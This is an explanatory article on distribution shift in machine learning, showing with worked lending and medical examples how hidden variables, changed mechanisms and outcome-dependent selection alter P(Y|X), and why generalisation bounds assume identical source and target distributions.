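# Covariate shift and concept shift: how hidden variables change P(Y|X) and why generalisation guarantees then fail

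## The two parts of a distribution that can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit a predictive model and the data the model is later applied to. For example, a hospital may adopt a diagnostic model fitted to another hospital's patients, or a bank may score this year's applicants with a default model fitted to last year's. The mix of inputs can change, so that some kinds of case become more common and others rarer. The relationship between inputs and outcome can also change, so that the same kind of case now tends to turn out differently. A model that has the relationship right will often still predict well on a new mix of inputs, but this does not protect it if the relationship itself changes.

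Suppose a lender wants to predict whether applicants will default. X is what the lender records about an applicant, simplified here to whether their income is steady or irregular, and Y is the outcome, default or repayment. Among past applicants, 80% had steady incomes, and 5% of those defaulted. The other 20% had irregular incomes, and 20% of those defaulted. These past applicants come from the source distribution, from which the training data is drawn. The applicants the lender will score next come from the target distribution.

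### Joint distribution, loss and risk

The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of input and outcome. The lender has four: steady and defaulted (4%), steady and repaid (76%), irregular and defaulted (4%), irregular and repaid (16%). Any joint distribution splits into two factors,

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X),

where P(X) is the mix of inputs and P(Y|X) is the probability of each outcome given the input. For the lender, P(X) is the 80/20 split and P(Y|X) is the pair of default rates, 5% and 20%. The split is a rule of probability and assumes nothing about the world. It also works the other way round, as P(Y) P(X|Y): 8% of applicants default, and half of the defaulters have irregular incomes, against about 17% of those who repay. Both versions describe the same four numbers.

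A loss is a number that scores one prediction against one outcome, for instance 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, or the squared gap between a forecast probability and what happened. The risk of a predictor f is its expected loss under a stated distribution:

R(f) = E[loss(Y, f(X))].

The same predictor has one risk in the source and another in the target. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, write both risks as expectations and describe the usual aim of the theory as bounding the target error by the source error plus some measure of the shift. The lender cannot compute either expectation exactly, but it can average the loss over its past loans, which gives the empirical risk. Choosing the predictor with the lowest empirical risk is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

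The best possible predictor is the function of X with the lowest risk, and one can find it one input at a time. Under squared error, the best forecast at input x is P(Y = default | X = x), which is 5% for steady incomes and 20% for irregular ones. Under zero-one loss, it is the likelier outcome at x. Neither answer depends on P(X), which only determines how much each input counts in the average. Even the best predictor usually has some risk left, since applicants with identical records do not all behave alike. Chen and Xia call this stochastic labelling, and they point out that older bounds were derived under the assumption that Y is an exact function of X, which rules out label noise and hidden causes.

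### Covariate, label and concept shift

Covariate shift means that P(X), the distribution of the input variables (covariates), differs between source and target while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but an image of a pedestrian should still be labelled "pedestrian". The lender faces covariate shift if a new advertisement attracts more freelancers, so that half the applicants now have irregular incomes, but the default rate within each income group stays the same.

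When only P(X) changes, the best predictor stays the same. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives the argument for a model that outputs a probability p(y|x) and is scored by the loss −log p(y|x). At any fixed x, the expected loss of a wrong conditional distribution exceeds that of the true one by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure of difference that is never negative. The true conditional is therefore at least as good as any other at every x, and so also on average under any P(X). The argument requires a model flexible enough to express the true conditional. A less flexible model has to trade accuracy at some values of x for accuracy at others, and the best trade-off depends on P(X).

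Covariate shift can also make predictions worse. The lender's 5% and 20% forecasts have an expected squared error of 0.070 on the old mix and 0.104 on the new one, because irregular earners are harder to predict and there are now more of them. No forecast from the same inputs would do better. IEEE's *Concept drift*, a reference page, describes a change in P(Y|X) as the case that actually harms predictive performance. That seems too strong, since the error rises in this example even though P(Y|X) has not changed.

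Label shift means that P(Y) differs between source and target while P(X|Y) stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates it with diagnosis, where a disease becomes more common but causes the same symptoms as before. Concept shift means that P(Y|X) differs between source and target, whatever happens to P(X). The chapter's example is that Americans use different words for the same soft drink depending on where they live.

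Label shift sounds as though it should leave P(Y|X) alone. In general it does not. Take a medical test with 90% sensitivity (it comes out positive for 90% of the ill) and 90% specificity (it comes out negative for 90% of the healthy). Among 1,000 people of whom 10% are ill, 90 of the 100 ill people test positive, and so do 90 of the 900 healthy ones. A positive result therefore means a 50% chance of disease. Now let the disease spread to half the population. The test finds 450 of the 500 ill people and wrongly flags 50 of the 500 healthy, and the same positive result means a 90% chance. Nothing about the test has changed. Bayes' rule gives the reason in one line:

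odds of disease after a positive result = 9 × odds of disease before it,

where 9 is the ratio of 90% to 10%. The odds beforehand go from 1 to 9 up to evens, and the odds afterwards rise with them from evens to 9 to 1. P(X) has moved as well, since positives now make up 50% of all results instead of 18%.

The exception is when X completely determines the outcome. For example, a positive result from a perfect test means that the patient has the disease, however common the disease is. *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes that in such cases the covariate-shift and label-shift assumptions can both hold at once.

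Label shift is often wrongly defined as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) unchanged, as in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025). *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012), which was written to standardise these terms, defines it correctly under the name "prior probability shift" but restates it wrongly in its conclusion. The wrong definition describes covariate shift, because with P(Y|X) fixed, P(Y) can change only if P(X) does. For example, the lender's new mix of applicants raises its overall default rate from 8% to 12.5%.

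### Support overlap

All these definitions compare P(Y|X) in the source and the target at the same input, so that input should be possible in both. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs that can occur under it. Support overlap means that every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source.

Comparing P(Y|X) between the source and target distributions is meaningful only for inputs that have some probability under the source. Chen and Xia show that the source distribution does not fix P(Y|X) for other inputs, so any value there is consistent with it. If the target includes such inputs, the average difference between the two conditionals over target inputs can also take any value. For example, a lender that has always refused irregular earners has no record of how they repay. If it starts accepting them, nobody can tell from its data whether their default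 rate has changed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this situation censorship and give the example of a credit model that decides who gets a loan.

Some standard illustrations of covariate shift fail this condition. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. People are confident that a cartoon cat is a cat because they know what the picture depicts. But the training distribution contains no cartoons, so it doesn't define a P(Y|X) for them that could stay the same.

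### Causal graphs

A probability distribution describes how variables are associated but not why, and the reason has a lot to do with which factor, P(X) or P(Y|X), is likely to change. Causal relationships are usually shown in a causal graph. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B, so intervening to change A would change the distribution of B.

Two variables with no arrow between them can still be associated if they share a cause, drawn A ← C → B. Suppose a patient takes two separate tests of the kind above, with independent errors, for a disease that 10% of people have. Neither test affects the other, but a positive result on one raises the chance of a positive on the other from 18% to 50%, because the patient is now more likely to have the disease. Conditioning on the common cause, which means looking only at cases where it has one particular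 value, removes the association. Among people with the disease, each test is positive 90% of the time, regardless of the other test's result.

A common effect, drawn A → C ← B, works the opposite way, because conditioning on it can create an association between independent causes. Suppose two fair coins are tossed independently and a bell rings if at least one lands heads. Among the tosses where the bell rang, tails on one coin guarantees heads on the other, while heads on one leaves the other with a 50% chance of heads.

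Selecting data is a form of conditioning, so it can change how variables are related without anybody intending it. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who have a steady income or a long credit record. Every borrower with an irregular income then has a long record, even if income and credit history are unrelated among all applicants. A relationship that the lender measures on approved loans may not hold for all applicants.

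A model can condition only on recorded variables. A hidden variable, written U, is a quantity that affects the data but is not among the model's inputs. If it influences both the inputs and the outcome, it is a hidden confounder. For example, a layoff at the local factory makes incomes irregular and also causes defaults.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues classify shifts by the direction of causation. In X→Y problems the inputs cause the outcome, and they factor the distribution as P(Y|X)P(X). In Y→X problems the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, and they factor it as P(X|Y)P(Y). By their definitions, covariate shift can arise only in X→Y problems and label shift only in Y→X problems. This rule is too strict about which shifts are possible, since the algebra of either shift needs no causal claim, but it has a reasonable basis, because the mechanism that turns causes into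 effects may well stay the same while the distribution of causes changes. Real tasks are also hard to classify this way. The paper's example of an X→Y problem is credit card fraud, because the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, but one could as easily argue that the theft of a card causes the odd spending. In the lender's case, low income plausibly causes default, whereas a recent missed payment and a later default may both result from the same trouble at home.

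### What the terms have meant

The term "covariate shift" goes back to Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 paper on weighting the log-likelihood, which proposed giving more weight to training examples that resemble the target. "Concept drift" comes from artificial intelligence research of the 1980s. According to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, early work on classifiers borrowed the idea from psychology that a person has mastered a concept, such as "triangle", when they can sort instances of it from everything else. If the correct way to sort them changed over time, the concept had drifted. "Dataset shift", meaning any difference between the training and test distributions, comes from the 2009 book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*.

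Researchers have never agreed on what "covariate shift" means. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, including Nitesh Chawla, collected published definitions of the term. Some mentioned only distributions that change or differ, while others also required P(Y|X) to stay fixed. One, from an paper by David Cieslak and Chawla, reversed the common meaning by saying that covariate shift occurs when a latent variable makes P(Y|X) *differ*.

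"Concept drift" and "concept shift" have at least three senses in current work. In the narrow sense, P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays fixed. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) both use this sense. The broad sense covers any change in the joint distribution over time. *Tackling virtual and real concept drifts* (Oliveira, Minku and Oliveira, 2021) uses the broad sense and distinguishes virtual drift, which affects P(X), from real drift, which affects P(Y|X). *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses an intermediate sense, in which concept shift is any change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes.

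In the narrow sense of the terms, if the lender's applicants and their default rates both change, neither covariate shift nor concept shift has occurred. Moreno-Torres and colleagues list such double changes for completeness, but say that the literature usually leaves them out because they are rarer and because "we currently consider them impossible to solve". They give no count to support the claim of rarity, and a change in a hidden confounder will ordinarily alter both P(X) and P(Y|X).

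From here on, "concept shift" therefore has the middle sense, in which P(Y|X) differs between source and target, whether or not P(X) also differs. Other names for this are "Y|X-shift", "conditional shift" and "real concept drift". Under this definition, label shift is a kind of concept shift except in the deterministic case, though an unusually simple kind, because a single change in P(Y) accounts for all of it. The source and target can be any two environments, not only two periods. An environment is a place, period or population with its own data distribution.

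The idea that unrecorded variables cause such changes is nearly as old as the vocabulary. Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, studied programs that learn from a stream of examples when the right answers depend on a context missing from the inputs. An earlier version of the paper notes that mild weather means one thing in Siberia and another in Central Africa. Their working case was a system that learned to move jobs off overloaded computers in a cluster. Its only inputs were the lengths of the processor and disk queues, but whether a given queue meant overload depended on the kind of work the machines were doing at the time.

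## How a hidden variable changes P(Y|X)

In Widmer and Kubat's cluster, a forecast based on queue length alone could only be an average over the kinds of work, weighted by how common each was among machines with that queue length. If the mix of work changed, the right forecast changed too, even though the machines behaved as before.

The same reasoning applies to any hidden variable U. Suppose U takes a few separate values. Summing over them gives

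P(y|x) = Σᵤ P(y|x,u) P(u|x).

Here P(y|x,u) is the probability of the outcome for cases with input x and hidden value u, and P(u|x) is the share of cases with hidden value u among those with input x. P(Y|X) is therefore a mixture, and P(u|x) supplies the weights. By Bayes' rule,

P(u|x) = P(x|u) P(u) / P(x), where P(x) = Σᵤ P(x|u) P(u).

P(X|U) and P(Y|X,U) describe the mechanisms by which the input and the outcome arise from their causes. Both can stay the same while P(U) changes. But P(Y|X) is the average of P(Y|X,U) over U, weighted by P(U|X), and these weights depend on P(U), so P(Y|X) will usually change as well.

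*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a confounder and illustrates it with medical treatment. Sicker patients are more likely to receive the treatment and less likely to recover. If the distribution of severity changes, the observed association between treatment and recovery may change, even though the treatment works as well as before at every level of severity.

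### A lender that does not record industry

Suppose the lender now records only whether an applicant has made a late payment (X = 1) or not (X = 0). It wants to predict default (Y = 1), and it does not record whether the applicant works in a shrinking industry (U = 1). Of the people in shrinking industries, 80% have made a late payment, against 40% of everyone else. Their default rates also differ. (All these rates are far higher than a real lender could survive, but they keep the arithmetic simple.)

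| | Other industries | Shrinking industries |
|---|---|---|
| No late payment | 10% | 70% |
| Late payment | 30% | 90% |

In the source, half of all applicants work in shrinking industries. Out of 1,000 applicants, 400 people from shrinking industries and 200 others have made a late payment, so two thirds of the late payers come from shrinking industries. Their overall default rate is

P(Y=1|X=1) = 2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 30% = 70%.

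Of the 400 applicants without a late payment, 100 work in shrinking industries, and the same calculation gives a default rate of 25%. The best forecasts a model can make from X alone are 70% and 25%.

Now suppose the share of applicants from shrinking industries falls from 50% to 10%, perhaps because most of those jobs have already gone. Out of 1,000 applicants, 80 people from shrinking industries and 360 others have made a late payment. Only 18% of late payers now come from shrinking industries, and the default rate among late payers drops to 41%. Among applicants without a late payment, it drops from 25% to 12%. Every cell of the table is the same as before, as are the 80% and 40% late-payment rates.

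The mixture formula gives the size of the drop. In both rows of the table, the two default rates differ by 60 percentage points, so P(Y=1|X=x) changes by 60 points times the change in the share of shrinking-industry workers among applicants with input x. For late payers, that share falls by about 48 points, so their default rate drops by 29 points.

A lender that rejects anyone with more than a 50% chance of default would go on rejecting late payers whom it should now accept. It might not notice the problem from its average error, because the old forecasts' expected squared error rises only from 0.201 in the source to 0.213 in the target. But the best forecasts from X would have an error of 0.166 in the target, where applicants are easier to predict. A lender that compared the model only with its past performance would see the increase of 0.012 but miss that the old forecasts' error is now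 0.047 higher than it needs to be.

P(X), P(Y) and P(X|Y) change too. The share of late payers falls from 60% to 44%, the overall default rate from 52% to 25%, and the share of defaulters who have made a late payment from 81% to 73%. This is therefore not label shift, which requires P(X|Y) to stay the same. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Shift Happens* that a change in a hidden confounder can change all three of these and P(Y|X) at once. P(X,Y|U), the joint distribution within each industry group, stays fixed, but the lender cannot use it without knowing who belongs to which group.

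A change in P(U) leaves P(Y|X) the same if U makes no difference to the outcome once X is known, or if X reveals U completely, so that the weights are all 0 or 1. When U has more than two values, the changes can also cancel out, for example if workers move from one declining industry to another with the same late-payment and default rates. They cannot cancel out when U has only two values, so any change in P(U) with fixed mechanisms changes P(Y|X=x) at every input x where both values occur and U makes a difference to the outcome.

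### Where the hidden variable enters the causal graph

A change in P(U) can produce covariate shift or concept shift, depending on what U affects. In each row of the next table, the share of applicants from shrinking industries falls from 50% to 10%, and late payment itself raises the risk of default.

| What U affects | Share with a late payment | Default rate, late payment | Default rate, no late payment |
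|---|---|---|---|
| Only X | 60% → 44% | 30% → 30% | 10% → 10% |
| Only Y | 60% → 60% | 60% → 36% | 40% → 16% |
| Both X and Y | 60% → 44% | 70% → 41% | 25% → 12% |

If U affects Y only through X, the graph is U → X → Y. Suppose industry makes people pay late, say because wages arrive irregularly, but has no other effect on default. Then P(y|x,u) = P(y|x) for every u, so this term comes out of the sum, the weights add up to 1, and the result does not depend on P(U). A change in the mix of industries therefore produces covariate shift, in which the number of applicants who pay late changes but the probability of default given late payment stays the same.

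If U affects only Y, the graph is X → Y ← U. Late payments are equally common in all industries, at 60%, so knowing X gives no information about U and the weights P(u|x) are just P(u). The default rate among late payers falls from 60% to 36%, but P(X) stays the same, so the lender would see no change in its application forms.

When U affects both X and Y, it is a hidden confounder, and P(X) and P(Y|X) both change. But a hidden variable that affects only Y is enough to cause concept shift, as the middle row of the table shows. The subtitle of Reddy and colleagues' paper, "Confounding Is to Blame", therefore does not cover every case.

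The direction of the arrow between X and Y also matters. Reddy and colleagues include the graph U → Y → X, in which the hidden variable U changes how common the outcome is and the outcome produces the inputs. P(X|Y) stays fixed, and the result is label shift.

The middle row also has a causal reading. P(Y|do(X=1)) is the default rate that would result if somebody forced every applicant to make a late payment, whatever their industry. Forcing X cuts its connection with U, so the rate is an average over P(U) rather than P(U|X). In the confounded example it is 60% in the source and 36% in the target, the same values as in the middle row. If somebody instead prevented all late payments, the rates would be 40% and 16%. Late payment therefore raises the default rate by 20 points in both populations. The observed gap between late payers and others is larger, at 45 points in the source and 29 in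 the target. The excess comes from the hidden industry and shrinks as U = 1 becomes rarer.

A shift in the confounder changes the average causal effect of X only if the effect differs between values of the confounder. Here the shift changes both rates under intervention, but the difference between them stays at 20 points because late payment adds 20 points in every industry. The average effect would change only if late payment did more harm in some industries than in others. Barboza and colleagues remark that the average effect changes even though the effect at each value of the confounder stays fixed, which is too strong as a general rule. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) says more carefully that the effect may differ between domains when the distribution of U shifts.

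### The same change with the variable recorded

Suppose a second lender has the same applicants but asks them where they work. Its inputs are X and U, and its forecasts are the four default rates in the first table. When shrinking industries lose workers, the distribution of applicants across the table's cells changes but the default rate in each cell doesn't, so for this lender the event is a covariate shift. Its expected squared error rises from 0.126 to 0.136, and no forecast from the same two inputs could have a lower expected squared error after the shift.

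So the same event is concept shift for one lender and covariate shift for the other. Whether a recession or a new hospital causes covariate shift depends on which variables the model receives.

*Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020) gives the example of a model that predicts heart disease from features such as obesity. Its developers train it on the general population and apply it to recent smokers in a rehabilitation centre, where the relationship between obesity and heart disease is different. If smoking is the only unrecorded variable that changes, the relationship is stable among people with the same smoking history, and recording that history turns the problem into covariate shift. The paper calls the original failure omitted variable bias. The omitted variable may be a confounder, a mediator (a variable on the causal path from X to Y) or an effect modifier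 (a variable that changes how strongly X affects Y).

*Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) gives a general version of this for models that receive a context and a further measurement. If only the distribution of contexts changes, the distribution of the outcome given both inputs stays the same, so the change is a covariate shift. If the model received only the measurement, the distribution of the outcome given that input could change.

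Leaving out a column is also a convenient way to create a concept shift on purpose. In one experiment, *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) trains a model in West Virginia without education data, evaluates it in Maryland, and attributes a substantial part of its loss to a change in P(Y|X). The paper suggests considering which unrecorded variables might differ between the two states, then adding education to the original training data. This can be cheaper than collecting enough data in Maryland to fit a new model. The example makes the remedy look somewhat better than it is, because the experiment's designers knew which variable was missing.

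The hidden variable can be simply whether a value was recorded. For example, a credit bureau's file might show 0 both for applicants who never paid late and for applicants whose history nobody reported. If every history in the lender's source population is reported, 25% of applicants with a 0 default. If half of all histories go missing at random, some late payers also show up as 0, and the default rate among the zeros rises to 44%, even though the applicants are the same. Adding a column that marks missing histories solves this, because applicants with a reported 0 then default at 25%, those with a reported late payment at 70%, and those with a missing history at 52%, however many histories go missing. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) proves that such markers restore the covariate-shift assumption when values go missing independently of the other inputs, or depending only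 on inputs that are never missing. The proof does not cover cases where people conceal a late payment because it was late.

But adding an input can also make a model less stable. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) discusses the diagnosis of lung cancer from smoking and weight loss. Smoking helps cause the disease, and the disease causes weight loss. If a wider screening programme finds patients at earlier stages, fewer of them will have lost weight. In the paper's causal graph, the screening policy affects only weight loss, so the probability of cancer given smoking stays the same, but the probability given both smoking and weight loss changes. A model that uses both inputs therefore undergoes a concept shift that a model using only smoking would not.

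This makes it hard to classify a cause of drift permanently as covariate shift or concept shift. Barboza and colleagues class changes in variables that have no recorded causes as covariate shift, and changes in all other mechanisms as concept shift. Yet they also prove that changing the mechanism of an upstream variable does not change the distribution of Y given all its direct causes. After such a change, a model that receives all those causes, and no consequences of Y, faces only covariate shift.

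In their simulations, they generated streams of 20,000 cases with a change every 2,000, and estimated P(Y|X) by fitting a logistic regression to successive windows of data. The estimate changed even under the kind of drift they class as resembling covariate shift. This may be partly because logistic regression is too simple to represent the true P(Y|X), so its best fit can change when only P(X) changes.

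### The linear case

When the variables are continuous, the hidden variable's influence shows up in the slope of a regression. Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, study a linear model in which an unobserved variable affects both the inputs and the outcome. With a single input, and with the hidden variable again written as U, a simple version is

Y = βX + γU + ε,
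X = U + W.

Here β is the true effect of X on Y, γ is the effect of the hidden variable on Y, and ε and W are independent noise terms with mean zero, where W has variance 1. Only the distribution of U differs between environments. v denotes the second moment of U, E[U²], which is its variance if U has mean zero.

The best slope b minimises E[(Y − bX)²]. Setting the derivative to zero gives b = E[XY]/E[X²]. To find E[XY], multiply the equation for Y by X and take expectations. The noise term ε drops out, which leaves

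E[XY] = β E[X²] + γ E[XU].

Since W is independent of U and has mean zero, E[XU] = v and E[X²] = 1 + v. Therefore

b = β + γ v/(1 + v).

The best slope b is the true slope β plus a confounding term that depends on v. Suppose β = 1 and γ = −3, so b = 1 − 3v/(1 + v). The best slope is then −0.5 in a source with v = 1 and 0.4 in a target with v = 0.25. Higher X is associated with lower Y in the source and higher Y in the target, even though raising X by one unit would raise Y by one unit in both.

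The fraction v/(1 + v) measures how much of the variation in X comes from U. When v = 1, the fraction is one half, so cases with X = 1 have an average U of 0.5 (exactly so if the variables are Gaussian). This lowers Y by 1.5, which more than cancels the direct effect of 1. When v = 0.25, cases with X = 1 have an average U of only 0.2, which lowers Y by 0.6. As in the mixture formula, P(Y|X) changes because X = 1 now indicates a different typical value of U, while the mechanisms stay the same.

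With several inputs and several hidden variables, Dharmakeerthi and colleagues derive the same result in matrix form:

b = β + (E[XXᵀ])⁻¹ Δ E[UUᵀ] γ.

Here β, γ and b are vectors, and the matrix Δ describes how the hidden variables affect the inputs. If γ is zero, the confounding term vanishes and only covariate shift remains.

The best straight line through a curve depends on P(X), so it can change between environments even when P(Y|X) does not. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues therefore take the case where the hidden variable and the other sources of X are Gaussian with mean zero. E[Y|X] is then exactly linear with slope b, and because b differs between environments, so does the true conditional mean. They point out that reweighting the source examples to match the target's inputs cannot correct this, since the weights leave P(Y|X) as it was in the source.

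They also comment that the best linear model shifts whenever the environment changes, which is a stronger claim than their proposition. They prove that if E[UUᵀ] differs between source and target, then *some* value of γ makes the best slopes differ. If the shape of U's distribution changes but its second moment doesn't, the slope stays the same. With several hidden variables, the slope may also stay the same when the variable that changes has no effect on Y.

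Their regressions also have no intercept, so the slope depends on the second moment of U rather than its variance. If the model has an intercept, the variance of U determines the slope and its mean moves the intercept. If a lender fitted the simple model above with an intercept in two regions where U had the same variance but different means, the two lines would have the same slope but different intercepts.

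Pooling such regions can give a slope that is right for none of them. If U has a variance of 0.25 within each region, every region has a slope of 0.4. If the regional means of U also vary, with a variance of 0.75, then U has a total variance of 1 in the pooled data, and a single regression line has a slope of −0.5. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship found within every group reverses in the combined data. Reddy and colleagues show the effect by simulating environments that differ in the mean of a hidden confounder. Y rises with X inside each environment, but a linear regression on X alone gives a negative slope.

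The true slope β is not necessarily the best one for prediction either. In the example, β is 1, while the best slope is −0.5 in the source and 0.4 in the target. Using β in the target would give a lower error than keeping the source slope, because 0.4 is closer to 1 than to −0.5. This holds only when v falls below one third, and for a milder shift the confounded source slope predicts better. *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (Bellot and van der Schaar, 2022) describes the same trade-off more generally. Causal and purely correlational predictors each do best under some shifts, depending on what has changed and by how much.

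### When a mechanism itself changes

P(Y|X) can also change while P(U) stays the same, if the mechanism that produces the outcome changes. Reddy and colleagues give the example of predicting which households receive food stamps in different American states. Each state has its own eligibility rules, so two households with the same finances and the same hidden variables may have different outcomes if they live in different states. Barboza and colleagues mention patients who become resistant to a drug, so that the same dose has less effect than before.

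Sometimes the definition of the outcome changes. Butler and colleagues cite the move from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria, which replaced signs of inflammation with signs of organ dysfunction and so changed which patients count as having sepsis. COVID-19 had no ICD-10 diagnosis code until April 2020, and earlier cases appear in hospital records as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. Similarly, if the lender began to count a loan as defaulted when it was 30 days overdue instead of 90, its default rates would rise even if people repaid as before.

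A change in the mechanism behind the *inputs* can have the same effect. Suppose the lender starts sending payment reminders, and the share of late payers outside shrinking industries falls from 40% to 10%. People in shrinking industries still pay late at the old rate because they don't have the money. Half of all applicants still come from shrinking industries, and the four default rates in the first table still hold. But 89% of late payers now come from shrinking industries, and the default rate among late payers rises from 70% to 83% because the reminders led people who used to forget to pay on time.

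Butler and colleagues open with a fictional case of this type. A sepsis model works well at the hospital that developed it but fails at another. The hospitals use different monitors, which would give different readings for the same patient, so importance weighting does not help. The hidden variable is the patient's real condition, and its link to the recorded numbers differs between the hospitals. The right remedy is to calibrate the monitors.

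We can also describe a changed mechanism as a hidden variable. Let U stand for the state's eligibility rules. Then P(Y|X,U) is the same everywhere, and the states differ in P(U). We can redescribe any concept shift this way. The difference from the lender's original problem is support overlap. The source contained people from shrinking industries as well as others, so a lender that recorded industry could have learned all four default rates. But if every past household lived under the old rules, a column recording the rules would contain a single value, and nobody could learn from it how households fare under the new rules.

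### Selection that depends on the outcome

P(Y|X) can also change in the data when nothing has changed in the population. It is enough that a case's chance of entering the data depends on how it turned out. For a given input x, Bayes' rule gives

odds of default among kept cases = odds of default among all cases × P(kept|default, x) / P(kept|repaid, x).

If the chance of being kept depends only on x, the ratio is 1 and P(Y|X) stays the same, but if it depends on the outcome, the odds change. Suppose the lender sells 70% of its defaulted loans to a debt collector and deletes them from its file. The ratio is then 0.3, so the odds of default among late payers fall from 7:3 to 2.1:3, and their default rate in the file falls from 70% to 41%.

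The default rate was the same after shrinking industries lost workers, but the lender should respond differently here. Of the late payers who apply for a loan, 70% will still default, so the old model remains correct for them. A model refitted to the newer file would badly underestimate their risk.

Such selection is common in medicine. Butler and colleagues give two examples, access bias, where barriers to care determine which patients appear in the records, and healthy user bias, where people who look after their health are overrepresented.

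### Why the data may not show which has happened

The match between the two figures of 41% is only rough evidence of a problem, because other parts of the distribution still differ. Deleting 70% of defaults leaves 48% late payers in the file instead of 44%, and a default rate of 9% instead of 12% among the rest. But a more complicated pattern of deletion would reproduce the target exactly. Start from the source and keep

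- all repaid loans without a late payment,
- 88% of repaid loans with one,
- 41% of defaulted loans without one,
- 26% of defaulted loans with one.

The four combinations of X and Y then have the same shares as when people from shrinking industries fall to 10% of applicants. A changed mechanism could also produce these shares, for instance if the mix of industries stayed the same but a new benefit helped people pay on time and avoid default. All three histories give the same joint distribution P(X,Y), so no amount of data on late payments and defaults could distinguish them. Butler and colleagues describe such cases as having "the same statistical signature but requiring different solutions". If the mix of industries has changed, the lender should start recording industry. If the mechanism has changed, it needs outcomes from the new conditions. If loans have gone missing from the file, it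 should keep its model and repair the file.

Recording more variables can help. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider a recorded attribute, such as the colour of a digit in an image, that correlates with the label without causing it. The label may affect the attribute, the two may share a cause, or the correlation may come from selection. Tests of conditional independence can distinguish these cases, but only if every such attribute is recorded, all of those correlated with the label are of the same type, and the real causes of the label do not vary with the environment. For example, if the label is independent of the environment once the attribute is known, the correlation comes from selection. When the real causes do vary with the environment, Kaur and colleagues conclude that observed data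 cannot show which case applies and that someone who knows how the data arose must specify it.

Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2026), in *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, examine which variables shift together when data come from several environments. Suppose a recorded variable W and a hidden variable both affect X. If the mean of the hidden variable rises, the distribution of X given W changes, but the distribution of W does not. Now suppose that cases enter the data only if some consequence of X exceeds a threshold. Moving the threshold changes both distributions, because W influences X and therefore which cases are included. Selection thus disturbs everything upstream of where it acts, whereas a hidden cause disturbs only the variables it affects directly.

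The method assumes that changes in different mechanisms are independent of one another, and that each mechanism stays the same between more than half of the pairs of environments. The theorem behind it allows only one hidden variable or selection rule at a time. Nanavati and colleagues also note that a hidden confounder can happen to affect a variable and everything upstream of it, which looks just like selection. In that case they favour selection because it needs fewer arrows in the causal graph.

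This happens in the lender's example. Industry affects both late payment and default, the only two variables on file, so both shift and no upstream variable stays the same. The method would wrongly point to selection. To avoid this error, the lender would need to record a cause of late payment that is unrelated to industry. Applicants' ages might work, if workers in shrinking industries are no older than anyone else. If the age distribution held steady while the default rates moved, deleted loans would be a less likely explanation. The lender could also ask its staff whether any loans have been sold.

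## What generalisation theory assumes, and how reweighting handles covariate shift

A lender with 100,000 past loans can test a rule on them and count its errors. Statistical learning theory describes when that count is a good guide to the rule's errors on future loans. One step in the proof of the standard result requires the old and new loans to come from the same distribution.

### The guarantee for a finite set of rules

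With late payment as the only input, there are just four possible rules. The lender can predict default for late payers only, for everyone except late payers, for everybody or for nobody. Let err(h) be the true error rate of rule h in the source, and êrr(h) its error rate on n loans drawn independently from the source. If H is a finite set of |H| rules, then with probability at least 1 − δ every rule in it satisfies

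|êrr(h) − err(h)| ≤ √[(ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

For four rules, 100,000 loans and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the right-hand side is 0.005, or half a percentage point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves the result in two steps.

The first step takes one rule, fixed before anyone looks at the data. On each loan the rule is either wrong (1) or right (0), and this variable has mean err(h). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent variables of this kind can stray from their mean:

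P(|êrr(h) − err(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

At the margin just calculated, the probability is at most 1.25%.

But the lender picks its rule after seeing the data, and the rule with the fewest errors may have won partly by luck. The second step therefore covers all four rules at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the four averages is off by more than half a point is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, 4 × 1.25% = 5%. So with probability at least 95%, all four averages are accurate to within half a point, including the winner's, however the lender chose it. Setting 2|H| exp(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the general formula.

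The margin depends only on the logarithm of the number of rules, but that number can grow very fast. Ten yes-or-no inputs distinguish 1,024 kinds of applicant, which allows 2¹⁰²⁴ rules and raises the margin to 6 points. With twenty inputs, the margin exceeds 100 points, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

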